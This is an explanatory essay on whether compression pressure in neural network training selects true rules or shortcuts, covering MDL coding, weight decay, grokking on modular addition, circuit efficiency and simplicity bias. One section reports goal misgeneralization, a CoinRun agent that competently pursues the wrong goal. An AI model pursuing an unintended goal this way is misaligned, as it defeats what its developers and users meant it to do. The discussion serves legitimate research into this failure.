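# Whether compression pressure favors learning true rules or brittle approximations

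## Rules, lookup tables and the cost of describing them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A large enough network can match them easily. People mostly care about how the network behaves on other inputs, especially out-of-distribution inputs, which come from conditions that differ from those of the training data.

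Many different functions fit any finite set of examples, so something other than the examples must determine which one a network learns. One long-standing candidate is a preference for simplicity. Engineers add penalties that keep weights small, and networks seem to have an inbuilt bias toward simple functions. If a simple process generated the data, this preference might lead the network to learn that process, but it might equally lead to an even simpler function that matches the process on the training examples and fails elsewhere. Judging which is more likely first requires a way to measure how simple a solution is.

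### One task, three solutions

In addition modulo 113, sums of 113 or more wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). Each input runs from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

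An exact rule, such as the schoolbook procedure above, gives the right output on every input of the task. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had learned a different exact rule. It assigns each number $a$ the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles of the two inputs. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With a single $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as well, so the network adds the cosines for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). These cosines reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel everywhere else.

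A lookup table stores each of the 3,830 training answers separately. For any pair outside the table, it provides nothing better than a random guess, which is right one time in 113.

Approximations lie between rules and lookup tables. They capture some of the task's structure and are right on many inputs but not all. For example, because order doesn't matter in addition, a table could store one answer for 17 and 60 and return it for 60 and 17 as well. This mirrored table gets every training pair right, as well as the roughly 30% of unseen pairs whose mirror image happened to be in the training sample.

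All three solutions have perfect training accuracy, so any preference among them must come from something other than the training examples, such as a penalty on the solution's length.

### Counting the bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle supplies such a penalty. It says that the best explanation of some data is the one that yields the shortest description of the data, measured in bits under a fixed code. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reviews its development since then.

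The oldest form of the principle uses a two-part code. A sender, by convention Alice, first writes down a model $H$. She then writes down whatever the receiver, Bob, still needs in order to recover the data $D$ with the help of that model. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the total as

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

and MDL selects the model with the smallest total. A more complicated model is worth having only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first. In tasks like modular addition Bob already holds the inputs, so Alice has to send only the answers.

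The second term is a quantity that anyone who trains a classifier already computes. A code in which Bob can tell where each codeword ends cannot make every codeword short: the lengths $\ell$ must satisfy $\sum 2^{-\ell} \le 1$, a constraint known as the Kraft inequality. A codeword of $\ell$ bits thus uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$ of a fixed budget, just as an outcome uses up a share of total probability. The best code for a model that gives an outcome probability $p$ spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on that outcome. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, sending that answer costs one bit. At 0.99 the cost is about 0.0145 bits, and at 1/113, which is blind guessing, it is 6.82 bits. Summed over the data,

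$$|D:H| = -\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

and this is the cross-entropy loss, as Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out. (Software usually reports an average in natural logarithms. To get bits, multiply by the number of examples and divide by 0.693.)

The trained network of Nanda and colleagues has a loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the pairs it never saw. Someone who already had the network would need only about 0.003 more bits to recover all of the roughly 8,900 answers for those pairs. On a task without noise, then, nearly all of the description length is in $|H|$, which ordinary training never calculates.

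In modular addition, each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so it takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits. The full table of 12,769 answers therefore takes about 87,000 bits, and the 30% training sample about 26,000. A random 30% sample contains a fair number of pairs together with their mirror images. The mirrored table stores each of those answers once, so it takes about 22,200 bits, plus a few for the instruction to ignore order. We assume that the exact rule can be written in 500 bits.

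| Solution | Bits for the model | Bits for the training answers, given the model | Unseen pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | about 26,100 | 0 | about 1% |
| Mirrored table | about 22,200 | 0 | about 30% |
| Exact rule | 500 (assumed) | 0 | all |

At this sample size, the rule has a much shorter total description than the table. At small sample sizes the table is shorter. A table of 50 answers takes only 341 bits, compared with 500 for the rule. The crossover, the amount of data at which one solution's total description becomes shorter than another's, is where $6.82\,n = 500$, or about 73 examples. Below that, an ideal compressor would memorize the answers because the table is shorter.

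The 500 bits is an assumption, and the crossover depends on it. In a programming language with modular arithmetic built in, the rule might take 50 bits and become the shorter description after seven or eight examples. In a language where numbers, addition and remainders must first be defined, it might take 5,000 bits, which moves the crossover to about 733 examples. A standard theorem guarantees that the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. But that constant may be larger than the quantity being measured. For a neural network, the architecture and training procedure together take the place of the language. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a learning algorithm can contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task,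 and that this changes how many bits a given solution takes.

Compression also requires regularities in the data. A large network can perfectly fit training labels that have been shuffled at random, but Blier and Ollivier prove that no code can shorten such labels appreciably. For $n$ random labels with $K$ possible values, every code needs at least $n \log_2 K - \delta - 1$ bits, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$. With $\delta = 10$, a code has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving more than eleven of the 26,000 bits. A network that fits such data therefore has to memorize the labels individually, however its weights encode them.

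### Pricing a network without writing it down

The two-part code becomes far too long when $H$ is an actual network. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has roughly 227,000 weights, based on its stated dimensions. At the usual 32 bits per weight, that makes 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times the size of the complete answer table. For well-behaved statistical models, a shorter code uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, where $n$ is the number of examples. This would reduce the total to about 1.3 million bits, which is still too many for a network that implements a few cosines. Blier and Ollivier add that deep networks usually violate all the assumptions behind that formula.

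The prequential code gets around the problem, because Alice never sends a weight. She and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained network and an identical training procedure, including the same random seed. Alice encodes the first answer using the untrained network's predictions, which costs her about 6.82 bits. Both of them then train on that first example, in exactly the same way, and so still hold identical networks. Alice encodes the second answer using the updated predictions, they both train again, and so on to the end of the data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the scheme in these steps. The total is

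$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ stands for the network after training on the first $i-1$ examples. (In practice researchers retrain at intervals and send the answers in blocks, since training afresh for every example would take too long.) When Alice has finished, Bob has all the answers, and he can train the final network for himself. Her message has conveyed both the data and the model.

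How many of those bits belong to the model? Plot the loss on each new example against the number of examples so far. The area under this learning curve is the whole prequential code. Had Bob owned the finished network from the start, the answers would have cost him only the flat strip beneath the final loss. The area between the curve and that strip is the price of not having had the model, and one can read it as the model's description length:

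$$|H| \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\log_2 p_n(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)\big).$$

On this reading, a model is simple if a learner needs only a few examples to pick it up. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) makes this connection explicitly.

In the modular addition task, a pure memorizer needs 6.82 bits for every new pair. Its curve is therefore flat, and the area under it over the training sample is 26,000 bits, the same as for the lookup table. An ideal learner that guesses blindly for 73 examples and then finds the rule needs about 500 bits in total. A real transformer does much worse. If it needed, say, 2,500 examples before it could predict unseen pairs, the rule would take about 17,000 bits by this measure. Most of that total would come from how transformers learn, and very little from the difficulty of modular addition.

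Large networks can compress their training labels surprisingly well, even when the description of the model counts toward the total. The labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits take 199,000 bits to send with no model. Blier and Ollivier used the method to send them in 4,100 bits, with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they cut 166,000 bits to 45,300. These totals still include some waste, because a large network tends to make confident mistakes while it has seen little data. One of the CIFAR networks beat blind guessing on new labels after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits its early mistakes had added.

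It is less clear how well the area measures the model alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the estimate and gives two reasons why it is not rigorous. Both terms in the subtraction are only upper bounds on the true shortest lengths, so their difference need not be a bound on anything. The argument also shows only that a short program for the model exists, not that it runs in reasonable time. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since justified part of the practice in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the extra prequential bits are, on average, an upper limit on a description length of the trained weights. That description uses a code adapted to the training algorithm, so its length is relative to a particular learner and is not the length of the rule in some neutral language.

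### Weight penalties

Hardly anyone trains networks by minimizing $|H| + |D:H|$ directly. Instead, people usually add a penalty on the weights to the loss. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and tends to drive many weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$ and keeps all weights small. The square root of $\sum_i w_i^2$ is the parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the network's weights.

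Weight decay is a close relative of the L2 penalty. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take as the original, each training step multiplies the weights $\theta$ by a number slightly below one before it applies the usual correction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t).$$

Here $f_t$ is the loss on the current batch and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For plain gradient descent, this update is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda' = \lambda/\alpha$. The penalty has gradient $\lambda'\theta$, so a step of size $\alpha$ subtracts $\alpha\lambda'\theta = \lambda\theta$.

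An L2 penalty and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, the most widely used family of training algorithms. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient too, so the penalty has little effect on weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed applying the shrinkage as a separate step, in a variant called AdamW, and proved that in general no L2 coefficient reproduces its effect. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) likewise states that the equivalence holds only for unmodified gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. In the standard implementation, those settings shrink every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient from the data loses half its size in about 700 steps.

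Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the training objective as cross-entropy plus a constant times half the squared parameter norm. Like the two-part code, this objective adds a term for fit to a term for complexity. But the norm measures how large the weights are, whereas the description length $|H|$ counts the bits needed to specify them, and a small weight can need many digits. A result about weight decay is therefore a result about compression only if a further argument shows that the norm and the description length rise and fall together.

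### Grokking

Modular arithmetic features in this debate because networks trained on it can jump from poor to good test accuracy long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on incomplete tables for various operations and tested them on the missing entries. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps but did little better than chance on the other half, with almost no sign of improvement before step 100,000. Test accuracy then climbed, and it was close to perfect at around a million steps.

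The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing a further 1% of training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. On some operations, the networks did not generalize within the training time allowed. For example, on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 they only memorized the training data, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

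The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Power and colleagues tried several changes to training, and weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. Yet their million-step run used no weight decay. In their own setup, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization (the general term for penalties and similar restraints on a network).

Grokking is not limited to arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*.

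### Failing at the task and failing at the goal

A network that adds numbers can fail only by giving wrong answers, but a system that acts can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, and compression might affect the two failures differently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by reward on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training levels equally well, much as the rule and the tables fit the same sums.

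The agent's failure was goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues a different goal from the intended one. If the agent had run into the obstacles, that would have been a capability failure, in which a system acts incompetently in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues formally test whether the behavior is more probable for an agent that optimizes some reward than for a mechanism that optimizes nothing. If it is, and the intended reward is low, the goal has failed to generalize. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If it can't, the failure is one of capability.

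The two failures call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment. Improving the model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent has learned a biased notion of reward, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) cautions that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, partly because a system with a badly wrong goal may look incompetent.

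### Four positions

Researchers have defended four broad views of what compression pressure does.

- Compression selects the true rule once there is enough data, because memorizing gets more expensive with every example and a general solution does not; Varma and colleagues argue this in terms of circuit efficiency, the size of the output score that a mechanism inside the network produces for a given parameter norm.
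- Compression selects the cheapest approximation that is adequate to the data at hand, whether one counts the cost in bits, as Marty and colleagues do, or by the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more parameter settings near a solution work almost as well.
- Weight penalties do not measure description length, so the failures of networks trained with them are no evidence against compression proper, which is roughly the view of Abudy and colleagues.
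- Training dynamics decide the outcome, through such things as the initial size of the weights and the order in which a network finds its solutions, and compression has little to do with it.

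## The case that compression selects the true rule

The case rests on the rule becoming a shorter description than a lookup table once there are enough training examples, because the table grows with every example and the rule doesn't.

The same reasoning rules out approximations that make mistakes on the training data. If an approximation is 20 bits shorter than the rule but wrong on one input in ten, Alice must also mark and correct the wrong answers when she sends the training data. This adds about 1.15 bits per example on average, so after 18 examples her total message is longer than it would be with the rule. If the approximation were wrong on only one input in a thousand, this would take about 1,100 examples. But an approximation that errs only on inputs that never appear in training needs no corrections, however much data there is. Shortcuts, which are simple features that predict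 the label in training but not elsewhere, survive for this reason.

This argument assumes an ideal compressor. Gradient descent doesn't measure description length, so the argument applies to real networks only if something in their training has an effect similar to compression. Researchers have proposed two candidates: the architecture's bias toward simple functions, and weight decay.

### Random networks tend to compute simple functions

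One way to look for an inbuilt bias is to set a network's weights at random, without training it, and record which function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a small network that takes seven binary inputs and gives one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a list of 128 zeros and ones fully describes the function such a network computes. There are $2^{128}$ such lists, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the architecture can produce almost all of them. If they were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

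Some functions came up repeatedly. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the $r$-th most common had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, which gives the top function a little over 1%. If that law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but no feasible sample could check the lower part of that range.

The common functions were the simple ones. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list, would be the ideal measure of simplicity, but no algorithm can compute it in general. The researchers instead used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is related to the methods behind zip files. It roughly counts how often a new pattern appears as the list is scanned from left to right, so a list of 128 zeros scores very low and a list of 128 coin flips scores high. Every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv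 complexity. More probable functions also tended to have shorter minimal logical formulas, so the finding doesn't depend on one measure.

The pattern fits a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the approximate complexity of the function $f$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. Since a probability of $2^{-\ell}$ corresponds to a codeword of $\ell$ bits, a randomly initialized network amounts to a code in which only simple functions can have short codewords.

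A trained network's weights aren't random, but Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks more or less evenly among the weight settings that fit the data, so functions produced by more of those settings turn up more often. In their small network, two training algorithms found particular functions about as often as random sampling would, with some scatter. They call this promising but say the question needs much more work.

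Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that nobody had been able to change networks' preference for simple functions much, so some other property might have been responsible for their good generalization. They weakened this preference in tanh networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. They trained ten-layer networks with each distribution on 64 of the 128 inputs, until the networks fitted all 64, and tested them on the rest. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ ways to label the remaining inputs did no better than chance. Networks with the wide distribution did significantly worse than those with the narrow one on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex targets.

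The weaker bias does badly because complex functions are so numerous. Even in the weakly biased networks, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancels this growth, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely before training. If the probability falls even slightly more slowly, complex functions are together more likely than simple ones.

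The experiment's results with 64 examples are awkward for the position, because the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, which only approximates it. More data corrects this. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits all $m$ training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about one chance in 850 at 64 examples and one in 720,000 at 128. As $m$ grew, the functions that training was most likely to find had complexities close to the target's.

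On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider initial weights likewise raised the test error. Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate all the probabilities for networks of that size, so their evidence there is that the results resemble those from the small system. They also couldn't make the bias much stronger than normal, so this work doesn't show whether a stronger bias would help. They say much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

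### Why a simplicity bias should help

Evidence that networks favor simple functions doesn't establish that simple functions are the right ones to favor. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises this objection to a family of explanations that includes Mingard and colleagues' work.

The argument starts from a theorem about simplicity in classical learning theory. The theorem concerns a whole class of models, such as all straight-line boundaries between two groups of points. It guarantees that performance on a large enough sample will match performance on new data from the same source. This holds if and only if the class has finite capacity, meaning a limit on how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. The individual models don't have to be simple, so a small class of very complicated functions gets the same guarantee. The curves $\sin \alpha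 x$ have infinite capacity even though they have only one adjustable number, $\alpha$.

The theorem is little help with modern networks because they can fit random labels, which makes their function class too flexible. Newer explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the particular function a network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions and doubt that a robust one is possible, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good method.

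Valle Pérez and colleagues do have a theorem that looks like a reply. Suppose a learner picks among the functions that fit $m$ training examples in proportion to their probability in a random network. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected error $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1},$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability that a random network gets every training label right. Apart from the choice of natural logarithms, $\ln \frac{1}{P(S)}$ is the length of the training labels in the code that the random network defines. So if the labels compress well, the error is low. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits in two classes, the theorem guaranteed an error of at most 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5% and 32%, and since guessing between two classes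 gives 50%, that guarantee is nearly empty.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this general kind are tight only when functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen code, which no theorem guarantees. Mingard and colleagues concede something close to this. Their strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners all do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, and the strong bias helps only because real data have structure.

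The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the claim that compression will find the rule that generated the data if that rule is short in the network's own language. It does remove any general assurance that this condition holds. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons it might. The world may be simple, or people may collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A third possibility, which seems the most credible, is that the bias toward simplicity suits some domains and not others. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual simplicity bias is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for learning from tables of data.

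In modular addition, a known rule generates the data, and researchers can look inside the network to see whether it learned a rule.

### The rule inside a grokked network

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart scores each candidate answer $c$ by a sum of cosines that peaks at the correct sum. They worked out how it gets there. For each frequency $w_k$ that the network uses, let $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for the angles $w_k a$, $w_k b$ and $w_k c$. The first layer turns the input $a$ into $\cos A$ and $\sin A$, and the input $b$ into $\cos B$ and $\sin B$. The middle layers multiply these together and combine them:

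$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

The network now holds the angle of the sum without ever having seen $a+b$ as a number. The output layer uses one more identity:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

For a given $c$, $\cos C$ and $\sin C$ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of two quantities the network already has, and the output layer can store these constants as fixed weights.

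This rule is exact because, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the cosine reaches 1 only when $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when $c$ is the correct answer. The argument holds for every pair, whether or not it was in the training set. The extra frequencies only widen the margin between the correct answer and the wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one, but at $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

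Nanda and colleagues edited the network to test whether it actually uses the formula or only behaves as if it does. They replaced its scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The replacement captured 95% of the variation in the original scores, and the loss on test pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The formula needs only ten directions in the network's last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). The parts of the network's output that the formula leaves out seem to slightly hurt its performance.

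The network memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its loss on those pairs stayed flat, but the loss it would have had without the five frequencies climbed steadily. This means the network was relying more on the rule and less on memory. Test loss barely moved during this period and dropped only afterwards, as the memorized part faded. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the rule formed and sharply while the memorized part faded, which suggests that weight decay was driving both changes.

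### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues turn that suggestion into a theory. It starts from their training objective, which is cross-entropy plus a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the parameter norm, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside the network that maps the inputs to a score for each possible answer. Their account of grokking involves two families of circuits, one that memorizes the training answers and one that generalizes.

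A network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its cross-entropy by making the correct scores larger, which makes its answers more confident. Larger scores generally require larger weights, which raise the weight penalty, so training settles where the two pressures balance. Suppose the network contains both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and the generalizing one is more efficient, producing larger scores from the same parameter norm. Shrinking the memorizing circuit and strengthening the generalizing one then lowers the total loss, even though no training answer changes. Gradient descent moves in that direction, and test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

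This explanation of grokking requires three conditions. The task must have both a generalizing circuit and a memorizing one, the generalizing circuit must be more efficient, and the network must learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. Without the third condition, generalization would not be delayed.

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with almost no network. Two fixed tables supplied the scores. Both were right on the training examples, but on the test examples the generalizing table was right and the memorizing table was confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusted only how much each table counted. When the memorizing table needed twice as much norm and was quicker to learn, the simulation grokked. The generalizing table's contribution grew noticeably only by about step 2,500, and then it displaced the memorizing table. When the generalizing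 table needed more norm, test loss never came down. When the two were equally quick to learn, test loss fell along with training loss from the start. Because the researchers put the ingredients in by hand, the simulation shows only that the explanation is internally consistent.

A generalizing circuit should be more efficient on large training sets because it already predicts new examples and doesn't have to change to fit them. A memorizing circuit needs extra parameter norm for nearly every new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same. With fewer than about five examples, memorizing is presumably more efficient. At some larger, critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient, which is the same crossover as before, measured in parameter norm instead of bits.

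This critical size should not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The constant $\alpha$ scales the norm penalty on both circuits equally, so doubling it doubles both penalties and leaves the same circuit with the smaller one. Stronger weight decay may make the network switch circuits sooner, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks took much longer to grok when weight decay was weaker. But it shouldn't change which circuit the network ends up using.

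### Four tests

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers that learn addition modulo 113.

The first claim was that memorizing gets less efficient with more data and generalizing does not. To test this, they needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They got pure memorizers by training on completely random labels, which leave no rule to find. They got pure generalizers by training on large datasets and keeping only networks in which over 95% of the output, measured by its norm, had the cosine form. Then they varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, and compared parameter norm with the score for the correct answer. To reach the same score, memorizers needed more norm as the dataset grew, while generalizers needed the same norm at every size. However, the random seed made a large difference, and the most efficient memorizing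 networks could be more efficient than generalizing ones.

The second and third predictions concern what the researchers call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. The subset contained no new examples and no errors, so the network's rule already answered all of it correctly. But if the subset is smaller than the critical size, memorizing its answers takes smaller weights than the rule does. The networks did fall back on memorizing: as the subset size decreased, final test accuracy dropped abruptly from near-perfect to near zero, and the results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other tasks. Many showed the same collapse, and for most the turning point did not depend on weight decay.

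Ungrokking is the best evidence that compression pressure is real, because it's hard to see why else a network would abandon a perfect rule that nothing in its data contradicts. It also shows that compression doesn't always select the true rule, since the same pressure drives the network away from that rule below the crossover.

The fourth prediction was less firm. Near the critical dataset size, training might end with one circuit or with a mixture, and a mixture would produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, with 10 random seeds for each. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many more stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing fully. Six in 200 is few, but the two circuits have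 to be almost evenly matched for the effect to appear, and the seed shifts the balance from run to run.

The two kinds of experiment give different critical sizes. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the rule reached it with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the circuits' relative efficiency, the starting point shouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. Both example counts are also far above the 73 at which a 500-bit rule becomes shorter than the table. A table of 900 answers takes about 6,100 bits, so if norm stood in for bits, a transformer would need a rather long program for modular addition.

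### Rule and table in the same network

More recent work supports the idea that the two circuits can coexist. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of all pairs modulo 113 after replacing some of the answers with random wrong ones. With 80% of the answers wrong, large networks still memorized the training set, and their test accuracy was poor. When Liu and Lu filtered the weights to keep only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, test accuracy rose to nearly perfect, which showed that the network had learned the rule despite the wrong answers.

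An ideal compressor would do the same. Half of the pairs is 6,384 examples, and listing their answers outright takes 6.82 bits each. Alice could instead send the rule, mark the exceptions and list their answers, which takes about 6.17 bits per example, not counting the rule itself. This saves about 4,200 bits, more than eight times the length of a 500-bit rule. So sending a rule can shorten the total message even if the rule is right only a fifth of the time.

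But an ideal compressor would not apply its list of exceptions to new inputs. In the network, the memorized noise affects the answers for unseen pairs and overwhelms the rule, so a network can contain the true rule and still behave as if it didn't. The filter works because Liu and Lu knew which kind of structure to look for. When they tried to separate the rule from the noise with a method that assumes nothing about the task, test accuracy improved much less.

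### Limits of the theory

One main limit that Varma and colleagues acknowledge is that their explanation needs weight decay, yet networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent has another built-in effect that also favors generalizing circuits and adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay weakens but still happens without it. They haven't shown that such an effect exists in these networks, and they regard their account as one part of the true explanation when weight decay is present.

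The other limit matters more for the general claim. The theory assumes two clusters of circuits with nothing in between: efficient ones that generalize but are learned slowly, and inefficient ones that memorize but are learned quickly. Modular addition comes close to this, although even there Varma and colleagues count mirrored tables, which get some unseen pairs right, as memorization. If a task has an efficient partial rule that is mostly right, the argument from dataset size no longer singles out the exact rule as clearly. For realistic tasks such as language modeling, Varma and colleagues expect many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Efficiency is also harder to define there, because no single circuit gets all the training data right.

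## The case that compression selects the cheapest adequate approximation

The argument that compression favors the true rule is weakest where a short approximation is right nearly all the time, and such approximations are probably common outside arithmetic. For example, the background of a photograph might predict the kind of bird in it almost as well as the bird's shape does, and take far fewer bits to describe. If so, a rule based on the background compresses the training data better, until correcting its mistakes takes more bits than the simpler rule saves.

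The strongest version of this argument is that adding data may not help a model learn the intended rule. A larger dataset rules out crude shortcuts, but it also makes complicated regularities that hold only where the data came from worth learning. The intended rule may give the shortest description only for a limited range of dataset sizes, or for none.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

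The worry goes back largely to an experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020). In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, they built artificial datasets in which several features each predict the label but differ in complexity, measured by the number of boundaries a classifier needs. A linear feature needs one boundary, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. In a banded feature, positive and negative examples alternate, so five bands need four boundaries.

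To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. In one test, each example had one linear feature and 249 banded ones, and every feature predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 banded features didn't affect how well the network separated the two classes, but shuffling only the linear one reduced its performance to chance. Four standard image networks, trained on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, also used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

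An ideal compressor would also choose the simplest of several perfect features, but a further experiment is harder to reconcile with ideal compression. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it could give the right label only 95% of the time. The other features had seven bands and were still perfect. The networks again used only the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the bands from the same number of examples and reached 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome.

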